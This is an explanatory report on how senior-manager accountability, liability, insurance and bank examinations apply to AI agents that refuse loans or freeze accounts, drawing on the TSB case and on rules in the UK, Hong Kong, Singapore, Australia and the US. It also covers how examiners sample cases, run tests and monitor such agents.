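The test under the regime is whether the manager set up sensible controls and reacted to signs of trouble. Managers have never had to predict what each human underwriter will do. They can't, just as the head of lending couldn't have predicted that the agent would start ignoring payslips. Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases about computer systems that managers should understand what a tool depends on, look carefully at how it was tested and approved, and monitor how well it works.

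Addleshaw Goddard considers a harder case, in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after being advised that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully prevent this. Customers' average wait falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but calls the point arguable under the current rules.

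Whether the manager is responsible probably depends on what they did after the launch. At 4,000 applications a month, a 5% failure rate harms 200 people in the first month and 1,200 in six months. Approving the tool may have been reasonable, but leaving it running after the failures became visible would be much harder to defend, because the duty also covers continuing breaches. The manager should also have asked whether the failures were concentrated in one group, such as people with irregular incomes, whose applications could have gone to underwriters.

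A manager must therefore be able to detect failures. In the earlier monitoring example, a bank that re-examined 1,000 refusals a month would have about a 97% chance of noticing the faulty update within two months, compared with about 60% for a bank that re-examined 200. If both banks ran the same unpredictable agent, only the manager who paid for the larger sample would have a good defence.

Long before AI agents, many senior managers were unsure how "reasonable steps" applied to their business and tended to want more guidance, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*. With AI, an executive may also be unable to assess the tool. The Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to judge the risks of opaque systems, and that worries about personal liability may be slowing adoption.

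### What the Mills Review and the FCA said in 2026

The Mills Review left the regime unchanged. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent wanted to change its model of accountability, and the review found that it still works well where AI is a tool, a collaborator or a consultant. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) adds that the regime can discourage firms from using AI to pursue growth without enough oversight.

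The Mills Review was less confident about agents that act while a person only approves or observes. These systems are more opaque, and their behaviour can drift over time. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports the review's concern that the regulator might be unable to identify a "de facto responsible party" for an AI-mediated decision.

There should always be a responsible person on paper, because the statements of responsibilities name one, but it is harder to prove that this person acted unreasonably. If the bank kept poor records, the FCA may not be able to establish what the agent did or what the bank's managers knew. A manager could then benefit from the missing records unless the FCA treats them as a failure in themselves. It should do so, because a manager can't claim to have been in control of an agent without being able to find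 out what it did.

The review recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies as agents become more autonomous, and the Treasury Committee had already asked for guidance on this. According to *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Aveni, the committee's report quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI.

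The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice covered accountability, but *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (Rundle, 2026), a lawyer's response, found that they revealed little about what the regulator expects. Six days later, the FCA published its page on AI agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the page confirms that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the AI is built in-house or bought. Firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

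This sets out what the head of lending should understand, but not how much evidence is enough, so Rundle's criticism still mostly holds. Even "autonomous" is hard to apply consistently because banks have no agreed definition of agentic AI, a complaint that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, made in its *Response to call for views* (2025).

The FCA could be more specific without setting numbers. For example, it could say what an executive should have seen before approving an agent that turns people down, and what evidence should lead to pausing it. A 2023 case already suggests how far an executive can rely on a supplier's assurances.

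### The fine on TSB's former technology chief

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its services to a new computer platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent, Sabadell. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost immediately, and all 550 branches had problems. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

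The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the move, and he was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly.

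Much of the case concerned a letter of April 5, about two weeks before the move, in which SABIS said it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests weren't finished, and SABIS relied partly on assurances from suppliers, some of whom described what they expected to happen rather than work they had completed. Abarca told colleagues in a single paragraph that TSB could rely on the letter. He didn't check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically, and the board papers didn't include the letter. He also hadn't made sure TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that launched earlier.

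The PRA faulted Abarca for accepting an assurance without challenging it enough. It did not expect him to foresee the faults in configuration, capacity and coding that caused most of the trouble. The head of lending in the example would be in a similar position after accepting a supplier's letter saying the loan agent was fair and accurate. If the supplier rents its language model from a developer, the developer's role is like that of SABIS's suppliers, and the bank has to ask how the supplier checked the model.

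The TSB case differs from one involving an agent's wrongful refusals. TSB's move happened on a set date, so the PRA could ask what Abarca knew that day, while an agent may change many times a year. Customers noticed TSB's failure within hours, but people whom an agent wrongly refuses may never learn that the refusal was wrong. Abarca also gave a written assurance. An executive who never asked about the agent would leave less evidence, although failing to ask can itself be unreasonable.

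The PRA relied on the conduct rule against Abarca, so his case didn't test the duty of responsibility. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the findings were about Abarca's own conduct, and leaves open whether a senior manager could be liable for the failings of people below them. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022.

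### Other people punished over automated systems

No supervisor is known to have punished an executive over a bank's AI agent. People have faced penalties over older automated systems, but mostly for different kinds of conduct. In 2013, the FCA fined Michael Coscia, an American trader, about $900,000 for deliberate manipulation using a program that worked as he intended, placing orders he meant to cancel.

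Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts, is closer to the loan agent. The government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, often wrongly. In 2024, an official inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct, including two heads of department who had already left. The scheme's basic method was unlawful and officials had been warned about it, so personal fault is easier to establish than when an agent goes wrong after an unannounced update.

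### Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and the United States

Other countries vary in whether they name an executive in advance and whether they can punish that person.

| Jurisdiction | Who is named | Main consequence for the person |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Senior managers, with a statement of responsibilities each | Fine or ban |
| Hong Kong | Managers-in-charge for securities business; bank managers under banking law | Depends on the law broken |
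| Singapore | Senior managers of core functions, under guidelines | Action by the bank, or by MAS under other laws |
| Australia | Accountable persons, with duties set by law | Lost bonus or disqualification |
| United States | No general regime | Fine or ban if the agency proves misconduct |

Since 2017, Hong Kong's managers-in-charge regime has required securities firms to name the people who run functions such as risk management and technology. The HKMA takes a similar approach to banks' securities business, but it doesn't cover lending decisions such as refusing a loan. Banks do have to tell the HKMA who manages their main businesses, and the HKMA's AI principles hold the board and senior management accountable. An examiner could therefore identify the head of lending, but would have no duty of responsibility like Britain's to apply.

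Under Singapore's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, in effect since 2021, institutions should identify their senior managers and hold them responsible for their staff and the business they run. The guidelines aren't binding, so much depends on the bank's own discipline. After repeated digital outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, its board cut the chief executive's variable pay for 2023 by 30%, or more than S$4 million. The cut was far larger than the amount Abarca paid, but a board might be less willing to act over wrong refusals that the public never heard about.

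Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024, is the closest to Britain's. Accountable persons must take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain laws, including consumer credit law. Under the Act, these steps include good controls, procedures for finding and fixing problems, and safeguards against inappropriate delegation. The delegation safeguards fit AI agents well, because giving an agent the power to refuse people is a kind of delegation. Banks must defer part of executives' bonuses for at least four years, which gives slow-moving lending errors time to come to light, and reduce them if the executives fail in their duties.

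In the United States, regulators hold the board responsible but usually act against the bank. The 2022 orders over Bank of America's fraud filter and Wells Fargo's account freezes were against the banks, not their executives. Agencies can also punish individuals, sometimes heavily. In 2020, Wells Fargo's former chief executive John Stumpf agreed to pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking over staff opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. But to ban someone, an agency generally has to show dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety, so an executive who merely checked too few refusals probably wouldn't be banned.

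Britain has the clearest system for a case like this one, but it is making that system lighter. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* aims to halve the burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable. In October, the FCA proposed letting firms notify it of some appointments instead of seeking approval. Lawyers warned that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Banks alone would then judge whether some of the people in charge of AI agents understand those agents.

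### Why the bank answers for its supplier

Supervisors in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere hold the bank responsible for third-party AI. The bank chose the supplier, can test the agent on its own applicants, and can stop using it. The supervisor also usually has direct powers over the bank but not the supplier. If a bank could transfer its responsibility by contract, it would have a reason to buy the cheapest agent and ask few questions. The PRA applied this reasoning strictly at TSB, where it wasn't enough for SABIS's suppliers to have contracts that complied with the outsourcing rules.

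It is fairer for the bank than the applicant to bear the loss from a failed decision, and the bank can then try to recover it from the AI supplier. Banks can object that they can't see how the model works, since a small bank can't make a large AI company reveal how it trained a model, and only a few suppliers offer the best ones. Addleshaw Goddard accepts that detailed checks on a proprietary tool may not be realistic. But the bank, unlike the applicant, can still choose not to let that tool refuse people by itself.

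European law will do little to shift that loss. From December 9, 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial harm such as a refused loan. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

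### What contracts and insurance cover

A bank will often recover only part of its losses from the supplier of its AI model. Suppose it pays the 2,600 applicants the average British redress of £215 each, or £559,000 in total. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a client paid over the previous 12 months. If the bank paid £300,000 in fees, it would bear at least £259,000 of the redress itself, as well as the cost of re-examining the cases and the profit it lost on 2,600 good loans.

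A bank might recover nothing from its AI supplier after a failed decision. The supplier may have promised that the agent would be available 99.9% of the time, but not that it would read every payslip correctly. When AI companies offer to compensate customers for legal claims, they mostly cover copyright claims. A large bank can negotiate for notice of updates, test results, access to logs and a higher limit on damages.

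Insurance has similar gaps. Cyber policies mainly cover attacks, data breaches and sometimes outages, so they may not cover losses from an agent that works normally but makes bad decisions. Professional liability policies can cover customers' claims, depending on the wording, but most of the 2,600 customers will never make one. These policies may therefore not cover redress that the bank pays voluntarily unless the insurer agreed to it first, which could discourage the bank from looking for affected customers who haven't complained.

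Some insurers have also started to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' policies. Others sell cover specifically for AI. One product launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025 pays out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It might cover an agent whose error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, but not one that has wrongly refused 2% of people since its launch, because that agent is performing as expected.

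Executives can't insure themselves against the fines. FCA rules ban firms from paying an employee's FCA fine and from buying insurance that would cover it. Directors' and officers' insurance can pay legal fees during an investigation, and these may cost more than a fine the size of Abarca's.

### When the customer's own agent acts

Responsibility is harder to assign when the customer also uses an agent. About 11 million British adults, a fifth of those with a bank account, would be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they had set, according to a survey for the FCA. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber £180 and it pays £1,800. The bank followed an instruction that seemed to come from its customer, but the customer had authorised a payment of only £180.

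The FCA and the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, recently published a joint statement on personal AI agents. On its own November page, the FCA asks firms to work out how they would recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get help, as Albu describes. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liability they would take on. The agent's maker may need a licence if its product arranges borrowing or makes payments, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA would have authority over a licensed maker.

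CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) reports that Singapore is developing a common protocol for banks to verify a customer's agent and check what it is allowed to do. If the protocol recorded a limit of £200 for the plumber, a bank that paid £1,800 would clearly be at fault. If the customer had set no limit, the bank would have a better case that the customer or the agent's maker should bear the loss.

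Until such protocols exist, many agents will log in with the customer's password, so banks will have trouble telling them apart from the customer. The customer can also lose legal protection. Under Regulation E, Americans who give another person access to their account are generally responsible for that person's transfers until they tell the bank to stop them. It isn't settled whether software counts as a person for this purpose. Banks have responded by restricting outside agents' access, which reduces their risk but may lead customers who want to use an agent to share their passwords.

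## How examiners check a bank's AI

A supervisor can act against a bank or an executive only after somebody discovers what the agent did. Supervisors mostly discover this themselves through examinations, in which their staff read a bank's records, question its employees and check a sample of its work. Federal law requires a full examination of most US banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller, well-run ones.

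State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. On September 16, 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published a playbook for examining AI. It contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The playbook also covers generative AI, which federal guidance on model risk leaves out (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*).

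The states' share of banking is smaller than the 79% suggests. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 state-supervised banks with 33% of the industry's assets, an average of about $2.4 billion each. Banks of that size mostly buy their technology, so their examiners will often be checking third-party AI.

### The document request and the inventory

Suppose a state-chartered bank has an agent that freezes accounts it suspects of fraud. The agent freezes 1,200 accounts a month, and no employee approves the freezes beforehand.

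Examiners usually send a list of requests before they arrive. *Examiner First-Day-Letter Response Mapping*, an unofficial guide for compliance staff, names the kinds of documents banks should expect to provide. The right-hand column shows how each kind applies to the freezing agent.

| Document | What an examiner could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model inventory | Whether the bank has listed the agent and named an owner |
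| Risk assessment | Whether the bank counted harm to customers or only fraud losses |
| Validation report | Whether anyone tested for wrongly frozen accounts as well as missed fraud |
| Change records | Which updates went live, and who approved them |
| Audit logs | What the agent read before each freeze |
| Training records | Whether the staff on duty know how to lift a freeze |

Examiners may first ask where the bank uses AI, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). Many banks will struggle to answer. Cain notes in *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* that suppliers increasingly build AI into fraud monitoring and customer service software, often with little visible change for users. Examiners should therefore check the bank's AI inventory against its supplier contracts and software permissions. In June, federal examiners were asking banks for maps of their AI use and details of their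 suppliers, and whether they had kill switches, The Daily Record (2026) reported.

Risk tiers help examiners decide where to spend their time. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve argued in July for lighter supervision of low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). On criteria like the OCC's, the freezing agent would rank near the top because it acts alone and can cut people off from their wages, while a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours would rank near the bottom. An examiner who accepted a bank's own rating of "medium" for the freezing agent might read the policy on it without looking at any individual cases.

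### Choosing cases, asking questions and running tests

The examiner should choose the cases, because the bank would be tempted to pick good ones. A random sample of 100 freezes lets the examiner estimate the error rate. Freezes that last longer than two weeks do the most harm, but if they make up only 4% of all freezes, the sample will contain about four of them. The examiner could add 50 of these long freezes and study them separately. Reviewing all 150 cases would take 50 hours at 20 minutes each.

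If eight of the 100 randomly sampled freezes turn out to be wrong, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 15%. The bank makes 14,400 freezes a year, so it probably wrongs between about 500 and 2,200 customers a year. This estimate is rough but enough to show that the bank has a problem.

Interviews show whether the documents describe what people do. American Banker expects examiners to ask how a bank monitors and tests its agents and who provides effective challenge. With the freezing agent, an examiner might put questions like these to the agent's owner, a validator and someone on the night shift:

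- When did you last overrule the agent, and what happened next?
- Who can switch it off at two in the morning?
- How would you find out that last week's update had doubled the number of wrong freezes?
- How many customers had to contact the bank more than once to get a freeze lifted?

The bank has no working kill switch outside office hours if the agent's owner says the night shift can switch the agent off, but the night shift says it has to call the owner.

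Examiners also want proof that a bank's controls work. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's note on a voluntary framework with 230 control objectives, advises banks to name an owner for each control, keep evidence that it has been working, and record how they fixed any faults. It adds that state regulators look to such frameworks for emerging best practice. A small bank can't realistically document all 230 objectives for every tool, which is another reason to start with the riskiest agents.

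The best evidence comes from running the agent. In a copy of the bank's systems, staff could put the eight wrongly frozen cases through the current version several times each and see whether it still freezes them. They could also switch the agent off and measure how long people need to take over.

### Findings and follow-up

The examiners then report their findings and set a date for the bank to fix the problems. When they return to check that the fix worked, they need more cases than they needed to find the fault. If a second sample of 100 contains three wrong freezes, down from eight in the first, chance could easily explain the improvement. With 400 cases in each sample, a fall from 32 wrong freezes to 12 would be convincing.

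The bank also has to find and compensate the customers it already wronged. An examiner who checks only recent freezes could close the matter while customers wronged last year still have not been compensated.

### Live testing in Britain

The FCA's AI Live Testing takes place earlier than an examination, while a firm is still trying out a system. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. *Live Updates*, an unofficial regulatory tracker, describes three phases in which the FCA learns about the system, looks at the firm's framework for governing and evaluating it, and then tests the system itself. Advai, an outside company, provides technical help.

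The first group of firms in the FCA's AI live testing began in October 2025. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) lists them as NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. Their projects included using AI to help customers resolve debts and to give financial advice, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026).

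The second group started in April 2026. Retail Banker International (2026) lists Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome, and reports that the trials involve real customers. These firms are testing investment support, credit score information, payments by agents, identity checks and money laundering detection. Money laundering detection comes closest to the freezing agent, because an alert can lead to a freeze. None of the published projects is an agent that refuses loans.

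The FCA won't publish its evaluation until the first quarter of 2027. Its October examples of good and poor practice drew partly on the programme, but they don't show how often any firm's system was wrong. The FCA chose the firms from volunteers, so they are probably better prepared than most. They are 15 of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct the FCA regulates.

Unlike an inspection, the programme also aims to help firms launch AI systems. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics unit, presents it as a way past "POC paralysis", in which firms never get beyond a proof of concept. A supervisor that helps a firm launch a system may find it awkward to criticise it later. Still, an examiner who has watched an agent handle real customers will probably ask better questions at the next bank.

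### How the European Central Bank looks at AI

The European Central Bank (ECB) has learned about banks' AI largely by talking to the banks. In 2025 it held workshops with 13 banks on credit scoring and fraud detection. The banks mostly used models built from decision trees, so the workshops provided little evidence about agents. The ECB then focused its supervision for 2026 to 2028 more specifically on generative AI.

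Workshops let a supervisor compare banks quickly, but the banks choose what to present. The ECB has much more control over the models that large banks use to calculate their capital, because a bank needs the ECB's permission to use such a model or make material changes to it. The ECB can send a team to inspect the model and refuse permission if the bank can't explain it well enough. A bank can launch an agent that freezes accounts without asking the ECB, because the agent doesn't calculate capital.

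### Whether supervisors have the skills and tools

Many supervisors doubt their ability to do this work. In a December 2025 study of 148 authorities, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technological innovation, and 54% lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models, according to a report for S&P Global by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues. Only 2% of the authorities used generative AI widely, compared with 30% of financial institutions. The authorities' biggest obstacle was data, because they generally lack the detailed, real-time information that banks have.

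Digital Transformation Solutions, one of the organisations behind the report, runs a technology platform for governments, so it has an interest in supervisors buying more technology. The authorities' answers about their own weaknesses are more believable, although an agency that wants a bigger budget also has a reason to say it lacks skills.

US agencies are trying to catch up on AI. Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that federal examiners have received AI training. State supervisors have set up an advisory group of academics, industry experts and non-profit organisations, and are looking for new supervisory technology from private companies. But Kuehner-Hebert's *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026) reports that regulators were still learning about AI in September.

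Supervisors are also starting to use agents. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an agent helps its analysts identify risks at supervised firms and suggests next steps. Reviews that took a week now take less than a day, and the agent can raise issues that people might miss. The OCC (2026) disclosed that it used AI to help prepare its framework for examiners, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

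The FCA particularly needs such tools because it is due to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA is exploring an agent as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, where it can draw on a billion rows of data a day. The FCA doesn't appear to receive similar data on refused loans or frozen accounts, so a better agent wouldn't by itself help it find customers who were wronged.

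Supervisors' AI tools can fail in the same ways as the banks' own. Suppose a supervisor has 200 banks, can examine 20 of them this year, and lets an agent choose which. If the agent wrongly ranks a bank as safe, nobody visits the bank or discovers the mistake, just as a lender never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. To check the ranking, the supervisor could choose two or three of the 20 banks at random instead of letting the agent pick them. If the supervisor's agent runs on the same language model as the bank's, it may fail to flag the bank's mistakes. A bank could also fairly contest a finding that the examiner can't explain without referring to the agent's output.

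So far, most authorities have used their own AI agents only for low-risk assistance and left the judgement to people. This limits the harm the agents can do, but also how much more the authorities can inspect.

### Whether periodic inspection can keep up

Harker thinks examiners already have a good template for this work. The federal agencies' joint examination council has no booklet dedicated to AI, but Cain expects examiners to apply their existing expectations to it. With loans, examiners have always checked a sample and judged whether the bank's own controls would catch problems in the rest.

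Checking a random sample of updates can work well even for agents that change often. Suppose a bank updates its account-freezing agent every week and skipped the required tests on ten of the year's 52 updates. An examiner who checks ten updates at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one that the bank didn't test, and doesn't need to understand any of the updates to do so.

The weakness of periodic examinations is that examiners may find a fault late. If an update shortly after an examination wrongly freezes the accounts of 30 extra customers a week, about 1,560 people will have lost access to their money by the time the examiners return a year later. The bank's monitoring should catch the fault much sooner, but if the monitoring is poor, nobody outside the bank will know. The wait could be longer for small banks. Compliance Alliance's *Bank Risk Management and Audit* lists an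 interim US rule from September 2026 called "Expanded Examination Cycle". Earlier rules with that name let more small banks go 18 months between examinations, so this one probably does too.

Periodic inspection works well for checking a bank's controls, but it does little to protect customers when those controls fail. The largest US banks have examiners assigned to them all year, which reduces this problem. A small AI-native bank could make just as many automated decisions per customer but be examined only once every 18 months.

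### Continuous data and independent tests

Fernández and colleagues want supervision to move towards real-time monitoring. A supervisor could monitor the freezing agent without seeing every customer's file. The bank could send a short weekly summary showing, for example, the number of freezes, how long they lasted, how many staff reversed and which version of the agent was running. At about 277 freezes a week, an 8% reversal rate means around 22 reversals. If a faulty update doubled that to 44, the change would be obvious within a week.

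A bank could make these figures look better by reversing fewer freezes, and the figures include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. So the supervisor would still need to check random cases from time to time.

Banks would object to the cost. If a feed cost each bank $100,000 a year, all 3,472 state-supervised banks would pay a total of about $347 million a year. If only the 10% of banks with the riskiest agents had to provide one, the total would be about $35 million. Using risk tiers to decide which banks must provide a feed seems better than using them to decide how many pages of policy examiners read.

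The confidentiality objection is stronger. In 2025, the OCC told Congress that hackers had got into officials' emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. A store of customer files from hundreds of banks would be an even more attractive target. Some files would also mention confidential reports of suspected money laundering. Weekly totals avoid most of this risk, so supervisors should start with those and ask for individual files only when the totals look wrong.

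Independent testing would help show whether the agent is right to freeze a particular account, which can't be judged from totals. A supervisor could commission a set of secret test cases and have an outside laboratory run them through the agent. If working out the correct answer took ten minutes per case, preparing 1,000 cases would take about 167 hours. That is a lot of work for one bank, but if 40 banks rent the same agent, it comes to about four hours per bank. Each bank would still need some cases of its own, since the same agent may follow different policies at different banks.

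Suppliers may resist giving outsiders access, and a set of test cases loses its value once it leaks. But testers only need to see what the model does, not how it works. The FCA can already make a firm pay for an independent expert's review, known as a skilled person review, so Britain could try such testing without a new law. The Bank for International Settlements' Project Noor is also developing methods for supervisors to examine AI models directly.

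### What a supervisor can do about a failing agent

Supervisors usually raise problems with the bank privately first. In the United States, an examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address. If that fails or the problem is serious, the agency can order changes, require redress, impose fines or restrict the bank's business. British and European supervisors have broadly similar powers.

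Federal agencies have raised the threshold for the first step, formal criticism. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* explains that when the OCC aligned these criticisms with the new rule, it published its manual on them for the first time. The OCC also dropped its separate framework for banks with persistent weaknesses but kept its underlying powers. Under its revised enforcement policy, a breach of its safety and soundness standards isn't by itself a violation of law. Consumer law would probably be the stronger basis for action in the case of the freezing agent.

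Supervisors have restricted banks' technology and growth. In November 2023, Singapore's regulator, MAS, barred DBS from making non-essential technology changes for six months after repeated outages. Germany's regulator limited the number of new customers that the online bank N26 could take on from 2021 to 2024 because its controls against money laundering were weak. A supervisor could restrict an AI agent in similar ways, by banning updates until the bank can test them or by capping the number of accounts the agent may freeze each day without a person's approval.

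A complete ban could hurt customers if the bank has no staff to do the agent's work. A supervisor could instead let the freezing agent keep holding suspicious payments but require a person to approve any freeze of a whole account.

As of early December 2026, no supervisor is publicly known to have restricted a bank's AI agent. In June, US supervisors were gathering information rather than limiting what banks could do with AI, according to The Daily Record. The closest precedent is the 2022 order that stopped Bank of America from freezing benefit accounts solely because of an automated filter. There may be restrictions the public doesn't know about, because US law keeps examination findings confidential and a bank can't normally publish them. If a supervisor privately restricted one bank's agent, other banks renting the same agent couldn't learn from that bank's mistake unless the supervisor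 told them.
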